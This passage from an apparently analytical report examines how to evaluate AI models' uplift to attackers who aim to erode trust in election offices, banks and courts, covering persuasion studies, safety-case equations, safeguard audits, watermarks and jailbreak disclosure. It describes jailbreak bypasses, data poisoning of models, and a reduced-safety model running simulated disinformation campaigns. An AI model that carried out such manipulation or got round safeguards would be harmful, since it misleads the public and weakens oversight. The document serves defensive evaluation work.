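The choice of institution and audience limits how far the results apply. Unlike a toxin, persuasion works differently in different countries. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model influenced financial choices most and health choices least, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a significant difference. A test on American voters therefore can't show how Indian savers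 would react to a rumour about their bank. Within a country, the sample should include plenty of people with fairly high but not total trust, for the reason given earlier.

Researchers can divide the path to distrust into steps and test each one separately, without writing a complete attack plan. This also keeps them from skipping the step where most attacks fail, which may be getting anyone's attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

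The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. The researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% of the group still never had one. A test in which every participant hears the message can therefore exaggerate an effect about tenfold. An attack on an election office might spread through the news rather than depend on particular conversations, so evaluators need a separate estimate of how many people would hear about it.

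The baseline without AI is easy to get wrong because attackers could already do a lot, as the flood of fake comments on net neutrality showed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) divides uplift into speed, scale and depth, and a fair comparison has to account for all three.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for capability evaluations. The researchers had AI systems compete with several groups of people to change participants' minds about British policies in text chats. The groups included random crowd workers, winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points. But when the researchers made it write replies of about 51 words at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching.

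AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. If the teams with and without AI may each send only 100 messages, the comparison hides most of what AI adds. Testers should run one comparison with equal output, which isolates quality, and another with equal budgets, which is closer to the choice a real attacker faces.

For outcomes, the task-specific survey questions recommended earlier work here too, but some participants should also see a version in which the institution really is at fault. Suppose that, before an attack, 70% of people trust an honest office and 40% trust a dishonest one. If the attack lowers the first figure to 55% and leaves the second alone, people have become worse at telling the two apart. If both offices lose trust after solid evidence against only the dishonest one, the honest office's loss is the damage. (These figures are invented.)

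Counting a model's manipulative messages is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and gave it only a hidden goal in another. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained these tactics when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was given only the goal, but participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

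Stopping rules matter partly because checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If analysts test for significance after each of five equal batches of participants and stop at the first significant result, a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm becomes about 14%. Payment can also end a search too early. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers got paid as soon as they reached half the unguarded model's detail, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive to continue. Organizers of a test of distrust should pay red-teamers according to the size of the effect, up to a limit fixed in advance, and should stop the test at once if any material leaves the test environment.

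### Scoring failures, volume and harmless requests

To score a visible failure, the red team attacks a closed copy of the institution's systems and records what outsiders would have seen. Researchers then show a fictional news report of the failure to one group of participants and a report of a success to another. The expected fall in trust per attempt is

p × (fall after a success) + (1 − p) × d × (fall after a visible failure)

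As in the earlier decision rule, p is the chance of success and d is the chance that a failure becomes public. Suppose trust falls by ten points after a success and three after a public failure. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% |
| Chance that a failure becomes public | 20% | 60% |
| Expected fall from successes | 0.20 points | 0.40 points |
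| Expected fall from visible failures | 0.59 points | 1.73 points |
| Total | 0.79 points | 2.13 points |

AI adds 1.34 points of expected damage per attempt, and only 0.20 of that comes from extra successes. A test that scored only successful break-ins would miss 85% of the added damage. If a failed attack makes people trust the institution more, its damage is negative, and testers should record it as negative rather than zero.

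Volume needs two measurements. The first is how many usable items a team can produce per hour of work, after graders remove near-copies. The second is how trust changes with the number of items a person sees. If trust has fallen by two points after one item, four after five and still four after 25, the last 20 items have no further effect on that person, although they might reach someone else. Counting sessions can make a campaign look much larger than it was. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert group had 92,308 sessions with the chatbot, but its members averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned a basic income.

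The hardest case to score is a set of requests that are each harmless on their own. An attacker might ask for background on how officials certify a vote count, help with a page layout, and a batch of short comments in different voices. A teacher or a novelist could want any of these. Graders should rate each request alone and then the whole set, without knowing who made the requests. The sample should include sets from honest users doing similar work, because otherwise graders could score perfectly by calling everything suspicious.

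A high rating for a set of model answers doesn't prove that the set would be useful to an attacker. To test this, a separate team can build a campaign in a closed environment using only those answers, and compare it with one that another team builds without AI. Evaluators score the finished campaign, even if each answer would pass review on its own.

Accurate statements can mislead in combination too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With no restriction on lying, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by about 4.6 points, although roughly 6% of its checkable claims were false. Fact-checking every sentence would catch much of the problem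 but probably not all of it.

### What existing tests measure

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest persuasion study, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to provide information moved it by 10.6. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

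These are large effects, but someone can change their mind about a policy without changing how much they trust parliament. The 2026 contest with human experts has the same limitation, although it also tested real behaviour. AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation, which they define as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Participants talked with the model or, in the control group, read cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition, ask for advice or give up part of a bonus, and they also asked about trust in AI. They did not test the model as a tool for producing influence campaign material, which is how an attacker would most likely use it against a court or an election office.

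The study by Costello and colleagues, which had 3,996 American participants across four experiments, comes closest to measuring distrust, because many conspiracy theories are about governments hiding something. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a participant's chosen theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Belief in theories the conversation hadn't covered moved in the same direction. Trust in AI rose in both groups, and slightly more in the group the model had misled.

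Some evaluations measure whether a model will try to persuade, so they need no human listener. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) covers 600 topics in six categories, with one model playing the listener and another judging each message. On clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade in roughly 56% to 74% of cases, depending on which models filled the other roles. GPT-4o is now old, and Costello and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. A model's willingness also depends on whether it recognises that a topic is harmful, so a high refusal rate on clearly harmful topics doesn't show how it would respond to the harmless-looking requests described above.

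Anthropic tests for influence operations more directly. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test that paired 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones. Its models handled at least 99.8% of them appropriately. In longer simulated conversations about influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time.

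By September, Anthropic was testing whether a model could run a whole campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests on simulated social media platforms that sometimes banned the model's accounts. The goal was to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame social divisions in the other. At the highest difficulty, a version of the model with reduced safety training ran each scenario eight times. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. The fully trained model refused the tasks.

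Those scores fell within the range for the higher of Anthropic's two manipulation tiers. A model in that tier must run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and Claude also played the people in the simulation. Eight runs are also too few to rule out rare outcomes. Even if none had produced a public scandal, the true rate could be as high as 31%.

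| Test | Main outcome | Closest measure to institutional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with a political statement | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with a policy; donations | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Belief or preference on one topic; small commitments | Trust in AI |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in one conspiracy theory | General belief in conspiracies; trust in AI |
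| *It's the Thought that Counts* | Attempts to persuade | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Quality of a simulated campaign | None |

None of these tests measures trust in a public institution as its main outcome. The experiments on the liar's dividend did measure trust in the media, but they didn't test how much an AI model would help an attacker. A developer could run every test in the table and still not know whether its model helps anyone make voters doubt an accurate vote count.

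### How many people a test needs

Adding a question about institutional trust costs little, but the sample may have to grow. To compare the average trust of two equal groups, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 / Δ²

people in each. Δ is the smallest fall they want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it exists.

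Detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations requires 15.7 / 0.1², or about 1,570 people per group. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a fall of that size is about five percentage points. That is the boundary between the two lowest non-zero scores for depth on the earlier severity scale.

A test of uplift needs at least three groups: one that sees no attack, one that sees an attack made without AI, and one that sees an attack made with it. The uplift is the difference between the last two groups.

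| Smallest difference to detect | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 | about 1,180 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 4,710 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 | about 18,840 |
| 0.034 (the covert effect in the field experiment) | about 13,580 | about 40,740 |

Suppose an attack lowers trust by 0.1 without AI and by 0.2 with it, so the uplift from AI is 0.1. Researchers who plan their study to detect an effect of 0.2 will recruit 390 people per group, and a sample that small would miss the uplift about 71% of the time. They might then report that AI made no difference.

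Measuring trust beforehand greatly reduces the number of participants a study needs. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the required 1,570 people per group to about 800. Velez and colleagues could estimate a tiny effect with 2,566 people, probably because they knew so much about participants' earlier views. About 19% of their participants didn't complete the final survey, and at that rate a study that needs 1,570 people per group should start with about 1,930.

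If participants discuss the attack, their answers are no longer independent. With groups of ten and a modest within-group correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 1,570 to about 2,280. Allowing discussion may still be worth the larger sample, since distrust often spreads through conversation.

### Protecting participants and keeping the test realistic

A successful test makes people trust an institution less than it deserves, at least for a while. Researchers can avoid harming a real institution by using a fictional one. Akbulut and colleagues invented non-profits, investment funds and food supplements. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their work.

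Nobody has relied on a fictional election office for 20 years, so participants start with whatever trust the researchers' description gives them. The earlier worked example showed how much that starting point affects the size of a fall in trust. A longer study can slowly build some trust first. Velez and colleagues had participants use their chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, and average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

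Using fictional material in a study can also require unrealistic rules. Akbulut and colleagues didn't let participants leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the non-profits didn't exist. In real life, such a search is one of people's main protections against false claims. A better design would include a small closed set of fictional news sites, so participants could check a story without leaving the study.

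Participants should be told before they consent that they may see false material, but knowing this may make them harder to fool. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants, chosen at random, received a general warning before they talked with a model that was trying to change their minds. As the title indicates, the warning offered some protection. A full explanation on the consent form could unintentionally do the same. An ethics committee may allow a vaguer description at the start if participants get the full facts at the end and can withdraw their data.

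Paid participants, however, give a story more attention than they would at home, which probably biases the result in the opposite direction by exaggerating the effect. Nobody knows whether the two errors roughly cancel, so a result from a consenting, paid sample can't safely be treated as an upper or a lower limit.

Debriefing can work well for a single false claim. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation corrected the model's falsehoods, and belief in the theory ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood.

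Trust may be hard to restore after a study that uses fake news reports, because participants who learn in the debriefing that a convincing report was fake could become more suspicious of genuine ones. The debriefing itself might therefore cause the distrust an attacker wants. Researchers should measure participants' trust in real institutions before the study, after the debriefing and again some weeks later. They should also send the debriefing to people who quit early, and pause the study if trust stays lower than before.

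Closed simulations avoid all of this because no human sees the material. They are the right place to test the most dangerous abilities, such as running a campaign without supervision, and testers can keep the output on isolated machines. But as the inconclusive result at Anthropic shows, a simulation can establish what a model produces without showing whether anyone would believe it. A sensible compromise is to test what the model can produce in a closed simulation and study how people react to milder, fictional material. Testers are then assuming a link between the two, and they should state that assumption when they publish the results. They can publish the aim, the type of audience and the grading method while keeping the material private.

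### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise can show what happens when an election office takes three hours to answer an accusation, which surveys capture poorly. Players take roles and respond to a fictional incident as a facilitator reveals it in stages. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become this kind of shared critical thinking, with legal, policy and management staff working alongside technical staff without blaming anyone for the weaknesses they find.

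An exercise about a break-in can work with just technicians and their managers. An exercise about distrust also needs the office's press officer, a regulator, and a reporter who will publish at a deadline whether or not anyone has replied. An AI company could send someone who knows what its records would show. Perhaps a dozen members of the public should also take part, including some who already doubt the office and some who support the losing party, because officials playing the public would probably find their own press releases too convincing.

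The game might begin with a stranger claiming to have altered the count, before the technicians can tell whether the claim is true. In the next round, the results page fails for an unrelated reason. Later, the technicians confirm that the count is sound, but the reporter learns that the office ignored an old security warning. After each round, the players representing the public privately write down how much they trust the count, how honest they think the office is, and whom they blame. They should do this before any discussion, so that the most confident speaker doesn't influence the others' answers.

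The player acting as the attacker scores points when undeserved distrust rises, not for getting into a system. That player may choose to fail, falsely claim success, or do nothing while other people argue. One member of the election office's team should be assigned to argue that the accusation is true. Majumdar and colleagues describe a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to challenge prevailing assumptions, and the office needs someone in that role for an afternoon.

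We recommend running the exercise twice, with the accusation true in one version and false in the other, without telling the players which version they are in. If the office issues the same confident denial both times, its staff have been practising protecting its reputation instead of finding out what happened.

A dozen people are too few to estimate a fall in trust, and one persuasive player can account for a dramatic session. The exercise gives more reliable results on practical matters, such as how long it took to issue an accurate statement, whether two agencies contradicted each other and whether anyone on duty had the authority to confirm the count. The public players' comments can also improve the next survey. If those players keep blaming the office for its silence more than for the attack, researchers should vary the length of the silence and test the effect on a few thousand people.

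## Checking AI safeguards for assumptions about motive

After testing what a model can do, a developer has to decide whether its safeguards make the model safe enough to release. It can explain its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Some safety cases make explicit claims about what attackers want, while others contain an assumption about motive that is easy to miss because it results from leaving a term out of an equation.

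### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm, for instance with a pathogen. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must show that the assistant with safeguards adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm, which could be measured in, for example, annual deaths or financial damage.

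Much of the argument is about time. The time-cost curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone invests a given amount of time in it. The willingness-to-pay distribution describes how much time different attackers will invest before they give up, so they pay in days, not dollars. The expected harm per year is

R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Expected harm per year |
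| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt |
| t | Time an attacker invests in an attempt |
| p(t) | Time-cost curve: the chance of success after investing time t |
| f(t) | Willingness-to-pay distribution: how common it is for attackers to invest time t |

The integral gives the average chance of success across attackers who give up at different times. As an invented example, suppose each day of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success and attackers give up after 100 days on average. The average chance of success is then 10%. With ten attempts a year and 100 units of damage per success, R is 10 × 100 × 0.10 = 100.

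Safeguards make the same progress take longer. To find out how much longer, the developer pays a red team to get harmful requests answered, grades the answers much as Sharma and colleagues did, and records the time spent. If an attacker facing no safeguards completes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

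Suppose attackers in the same example must spend nine days on evasion for every day of useful work. Only 10 of their 100 days are now useful, so the average chance of success falls to 1% and R falls to 10.

The developer also estimates R for a world without the assistant, using a separate success curve, and subtracts it. The difference is the assistant's uplift, which has to stay below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the threshold. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a response within a month was quick enough.

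### Which assumptions fail

The uplift calculation depends on six stated assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

| Stated assumption | Does it hold for an attacker who wants distrust? |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of effort | No, a false claim can take an afternoon |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | Probably not, since elections and bank scares attract attempts |
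| Attempts are independent | No, news of one can prompt imitators and make the next more alarming |
| AI changes the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes | No, it can also make a failure more visible |
| Attackers make the same requests with or without safeguards | Doubtful, because harmless requests may be enough |
| Extra requests per day bring little benefit | Not for floods of comments, which depend on volume |

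A more important assumption isn't on the list. Like the model by Murray and colleagues, the equation counts every failed attempt as harmless.

Cautious values for p(t) won't fix this. A developer could instead redefine success as any attempt the public hears about, and the equation would still work. But the red team's results would then be the wrong evidence, because the number of harmful requests the team gets the model to answer is a poor predictor of whether an attempt will reach the news.

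The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It describes such a case as difficult to make when a few requests can cause serious harm or when there are many routes to harm, and it leaves harms that happen quickly as an open question. Attacks on trust can have all of these features. For example, a month's delay in responding would be far too long for an attack made days before an election.

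### Claims about what nobody would want

The example's supporting evidence also relies on an assumption about motive. The developer has to show that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as it will after release. One threat to this is data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave in particular circumstances. The safety case treats this threat as implausible because nobody who might poison a model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens.

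That argument depends entirely on motive, with no evidence that poisoning is difficult or that the developer would notice it. The conclusion may well be right for pathogens, since a state able to tamper with a leading model has little reason to arm amateurs. But a state might poison a model so that people discover the tampering, and then it wouldn't matter whether any novice benefited. A developer who reused the argument for attacks on trust would wrongly rule out this threat, because the attacker doesn't need a motive to help novices.

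Another claim is that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Someone who wanted to humiliate the developer would have the motive, so for them the claim would depend only on ability. The case also includes the claim that an AI model is unlikely to have goals of its own that would lead it to help novices cause this harm, which is an assumption about the model's motives.

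The developer should check each of these claims by removing the sentence about motive and seeing whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. For data poisoning, that evidence would cover who can alter the training data, what checks the data goes through, and how often testers find poisoned test data planted by colleagues.

### Adding visible failures to the equation

The missing harm needs two more symbols. Let v be the chance that a failed attempt becomes public, and G the damage to deserved trust if it does. The extended equation is

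R = a∫[p(t)D + (1 − p(t))vG]f(t)dt

G measures harm to the public, whereas L in the attacker's decision rule measured the attacker's gain. Like L, G can be negative.

If a and D keep their earlier invented values of 10 and 100, and v = 0.5 and G = 10, an average failure does five units of damage, one-twentieth of what a success does.

| Illustrative case | Average chance of success | Harm from successes | Harm from visible failures | Total |
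|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.10 | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| Safeguards | 0.01 | 10 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| Perfect safeguards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The safeguards cut the risk by 90% in the original equation, from 100 to 10, but by 59% in the extended one, from 145 to 59.5. Harm from visible failures rises slightly because more attempts fail. Even perfect safeguards can't reduce the total below 50 unless they also discourage attempts or make failures less visible or less damaging.

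Safeguards might stop attempts before they become public. If the model refuses a request and the attacker gives up, nobody else hears about it, whereas a failed break-in at a hospital is much harder to miss. If safeguards stopped most attempts so early that v fell to 0.1, the total would fall by 86% to 19.9. A developer should therefore estimate v separately for attempts that end at the model and attempts that fail in the outside world.

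With the extended equation, a developer also has to subtract the damage from failed attempts that people would make without AI. If the assistant changes only the chance of success, the uplift is slightly smaller than in the original model, because every extra success replaces a failure that would have done some damage. The new term adds to uplift only if AI makes attempts more frequent, more visible or more damaging.

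Suppose that without AI there would be five attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and that v and G stay the same. The risk without AI is about 27.4, so the assistant with safeguards adds about 32. The original equation gives an uplift of 7.5. With a threshold of 20, the assistant would pass under the original equation but fail under the revised one, mostly because AI doubled the number of attempts. The safety case treats that number as fixed, and a red team can't measure it.

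D and G can be added only if they share a unit, and converting between deaths and lost trust is hard to defend. A developer who doesn't want to make that conversion can report the two kinds of harm separately, with a limit for each.

### A minor bypass that took a model offline

In June 2026, a reported weakness in one model's safeguards had consequences far out of proportion to the technical danger. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong protections against misuse for hacking. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals, reportedly after warnings that Amazon researchers had bypassed those protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

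Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. By Anthropic's account, the bypass had led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities that several weaker models could also find. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model the company tested could do the same.

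Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, although it reports that government testers agreed the safeguards were very strong. Nobody here seems to have wanted to destroy trust, but someone who wanted the public to think AI safeguards were worthless could have hoped for a similar result from an equally minor finding.

Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks like this one. It scores how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding gets the lowest rating, "Informational". Based on Anthropic's own account, the June bypass would probably get that rating, even though it took a leading model offline for almost three weeks.

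None of the four scores measures public reaction. A technique that everyone knows about gets the top mark for being easy to find, but only because more attackers could copy it. Anthropic can raise a rating at its discretion, though the reasons it lists all concern technical danger. Scoring at other companies could also leave out public reaction, since Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to develop common scoring with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

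Adding publicity to the main score would be a mistake, because anyone could then get a trivial bypass treated as an emergency by publicizing it enough. A separate rating for likely public consequences would be better, because the developer could use it to decide when to prepare an explanation without pulling engineers away from a more dangerous problem.

### An audit of ten safeguards

The table lists the safeguards from the example safety case and several others that developers use. Most were designed for people who need something from the model and fear losing it.

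| Safeguard | What it assumes about the misuser | Does this hold for someone who wants distrust? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Needs an answer that looks harmful | Often not | Train the model to decline deceptive acts, such as forging an official notice, on any topic |
| Classifiers | Needs content about a listed danger | For break-ins, yes; for false claims, often not | Review related requests together |
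| Identity checks | Fears exposure | For most state operators and insiders, but not hoaxers who plan to confess | Use them to find accounts that one person controls |
| Bans | Needs the account for a long time | Not if the work takes an afternoon | Act quickly, and on linked accounts |
| Reports to police | Fears prison | Not always, and the conduct may be legal | Warn the targeted institution too |
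| Jailbreak bounties | Prefers cash to publicity | Often not | Offer credit and a publication date, and prepare for surprises |
| Patching | Needs a technique to keep working | One published example may be enough | Keep records that can confirm or disprove a published answer |
| Pricing and rate limits | Wants a profit or needs volume | For floods, but not for a single fake | Apply limits across linked accounts |
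| Watermarks and provenance labels | Wants AI content to pass as real | Sometimes the reverse | Sign authentic material and show what AI changed |
| Monitoring for fraud | Wants money | No | Look for false identities and invented evidence |

Refusals and classifiers work best when the act itself is harmful. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block help with defacing websites or flooding them with traffic, whether the user wants to collect a ransom or frighten voters. They also show the limits of this approach, because Anthropic designed them to exclude fraud and scams that involve no hacking. Anthropic says separate classifiers cover some of the excluded activities.

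The common way of measuring a safeguard's strength has the same limit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, rates safeguards by what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks as the main concerns. It finds that protection varies greatly between companies, so an attacker refused by one model could try another. A high cost helps against attackers who need a jailbreak, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants a few dozen ordinary paragraphs, which almost any model will write.

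Identity checks can also fail to provide the information a defender needs. Anthropic knew a lot about its customers in June but couldn't tell which were foreign nationals. An election office would mostly want to know whether 50 accounts belong to one person, and checking that each user has a valid payment card may not reveal that.

Whether a rate limit helps depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Suppose, for example, that each account may generate 200 comments a day. An attacker with one account would need 50 days to write 10,000 comments, and the consultation may have closed by then. With 50 accounts, the attacker would need one day, so the limit protects the consultation only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker. The limit does not stop an attacker who needs only one convincing forgery.

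In the example safety case, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user and finally bans them. Each ban delays the attacker, which matters when the project takes months. A user preparing a hoax may finish before even the first suspension. People who want a confrontation might also display the ban as proof that they frightened a powerful company.

The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to stop newly found jailbreaks. This is good practice against every attacker, but someone who only wants to embarrass the developer needs a technique to work just once. They may not need it to work at all, since anyone can fake a screenshot of a shocking answer. In that case, records that show whether the model wrote the answer are more useful than another patch, although keeping them reduces users' privacy.

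Bounties depend most clearly on motive, since they assume that people who find jailbreaks will sell them. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in which 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. The developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Both schemes can keep a technique from a thief or a bomb-maker by outbidding them, but neither works if the person who has it would rather publish it for nothing than sell it.

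Honest researchers sometimes prefer publicity too, because it may be the only way to get a problem fixed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action. A developer could improve this by crediting researchers and agreeing with them on a date after which they may publish. Honest researchers would then get the publicity they want once the fix is ready. This won't satisfy someone who wants a scandal, so the developer should also assume that some jailbreaks will be published without warning.

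Fraud monitoring has the same blind spot as the market surveillance described earlier. It looks for payments, stolen credentials and victims who complain, and a campaign against a court may produce none of these. The developer could look instead for a user who invents dozens of eyewitnesses or writes notices in the name of an agency they don't work for. Honest users do similar things, so a human should review the whole set of outputs before the developer acts.

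### When labels discredit real material

Watermarks and provenance labels are meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content, and a provenance label is a signed record of where a file came from and what happened to it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which helps them comply, has around 190 signatories, including Anthropic.

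Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method for text. When several words would fit equally well, a model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice, and anyone with the key can test whether a passage fits the pattern. The test gives a probability that Claude was involved. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, doesn't identify the user, and works poorly on short passages.

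A text watermark is therefore a weak deterrent even against people who fear exposure. It could even help an attacker who wants to spread general doubt, because exposing any fake can add to that doubt. The attacker can also point to a genuine watermark on an honest document to cast doubt on it. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press offices using Claude to clean up, translate or format human-drafted releases could stamp them with an AI signature.

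The concern is justified for translation. Claude chooses every word, so the Spanish version of a health agency's accurate warning could carry a full watermark. Light proofreading probably leaves too few of Claude's word choices to detect. An agency that uses AI for translation would be wise to say so on the page, before an opponent presents the watermark as a discovery.

Pictures are more vulnerable. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. The report comes from Microsoft, which co-founded the main standard for provenance labels, so its frank account of the weaknesses is somewhat more credible. Some of these attacks use false labels, while others exploit accurate ones. For example, an attacker can use AI to alter a trivial part of a real photograph so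 that a crude checking tool reports the picture as AI-generated.

During the war in the Middle East, the news agency AFP investigated a photo of an American pilot facing a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet (Al-Monitor, 2026). The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, and the image contained Google's watermark for AI content. The event was real, but somebody had used AI to "enhance" the picture. A reader who stopped at the watermark would have wrongly concluded that the event was fabricated.

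People have also discredited authentic images without using a watermark. After the strikes on Tehran in June 2025, the fact-checkers at Factnameh, writing for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), found authentic photos that people had labelled as fake. They had expected old images to circulate as new. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes a purported technical analysis of a photo from Iran, with a colourful heatmap, that circulated during the 2026 war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes people dismissing documentation of war crimes as fabricated before anyone had examined it. All this makes it easier for liars to benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake (the liar's dividend), because they can now point to something that looks like proof.

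Well-meaning people can cause the same problem. Tech Policy Press reported that AI-enhanced images of real Iranian women protesters cast doubt on genuine material about them.

Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. The tools should also show which part of an image was edited and, where possible, a small copy of the original. A viewer can then see, for example, that AI changed a patch of sky but not the bodies in the street. The organisations that run the tools also need to update their lists of trusted signers so that a stolen signing certificate stops working.

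Institutions can also use the same technology to sign their own material. If an election office signs its notices and its footage of the count, people can check that a file came from the office and hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the contents are true, because a dishonest office can sign a lie. And as signed media becomes normal, people may start to distrust anything unsigned, including a bystander's video of police violence. Checking tools should therefore report a missing signature as "unknown", never as "suspicious".

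Young and colleagues also describe an internal Microsoft analysis of 14 kinds of risk, including disinformation and the liar's dividend. The analysts listed deterring attackers through fear of the consequences as a possible benefit of the methods they assessed. For some of the risks, they expected that no method used alone would reduce harm much. Anyone who counts labels as a deterrent in a safety case should specify which attackers the labels would deter.

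### What works whatever the motive

The most reliable safeguards prevent a specific act equally well whether the person wants money, fame or chaos. Examples include blocking help with defacement and refusing to forge a bank's closure notice. Patching also helps against everyone, within its limits. Bounties, reports to police and fraud monitoring depend heavily on motive. They are still worth having, since most misusers probably want money or fear prison, but a safety case shouldn't rely fully on them against the rest.

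Some of the best protection lies outside the model. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their example, but note that making society more resilient would reduce either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does. In the extended equation, resilience can also reduce the damage from a visible failure. Paper ballots that observers can recount limit that damage for an election office, as deposit insurance does for a bank.

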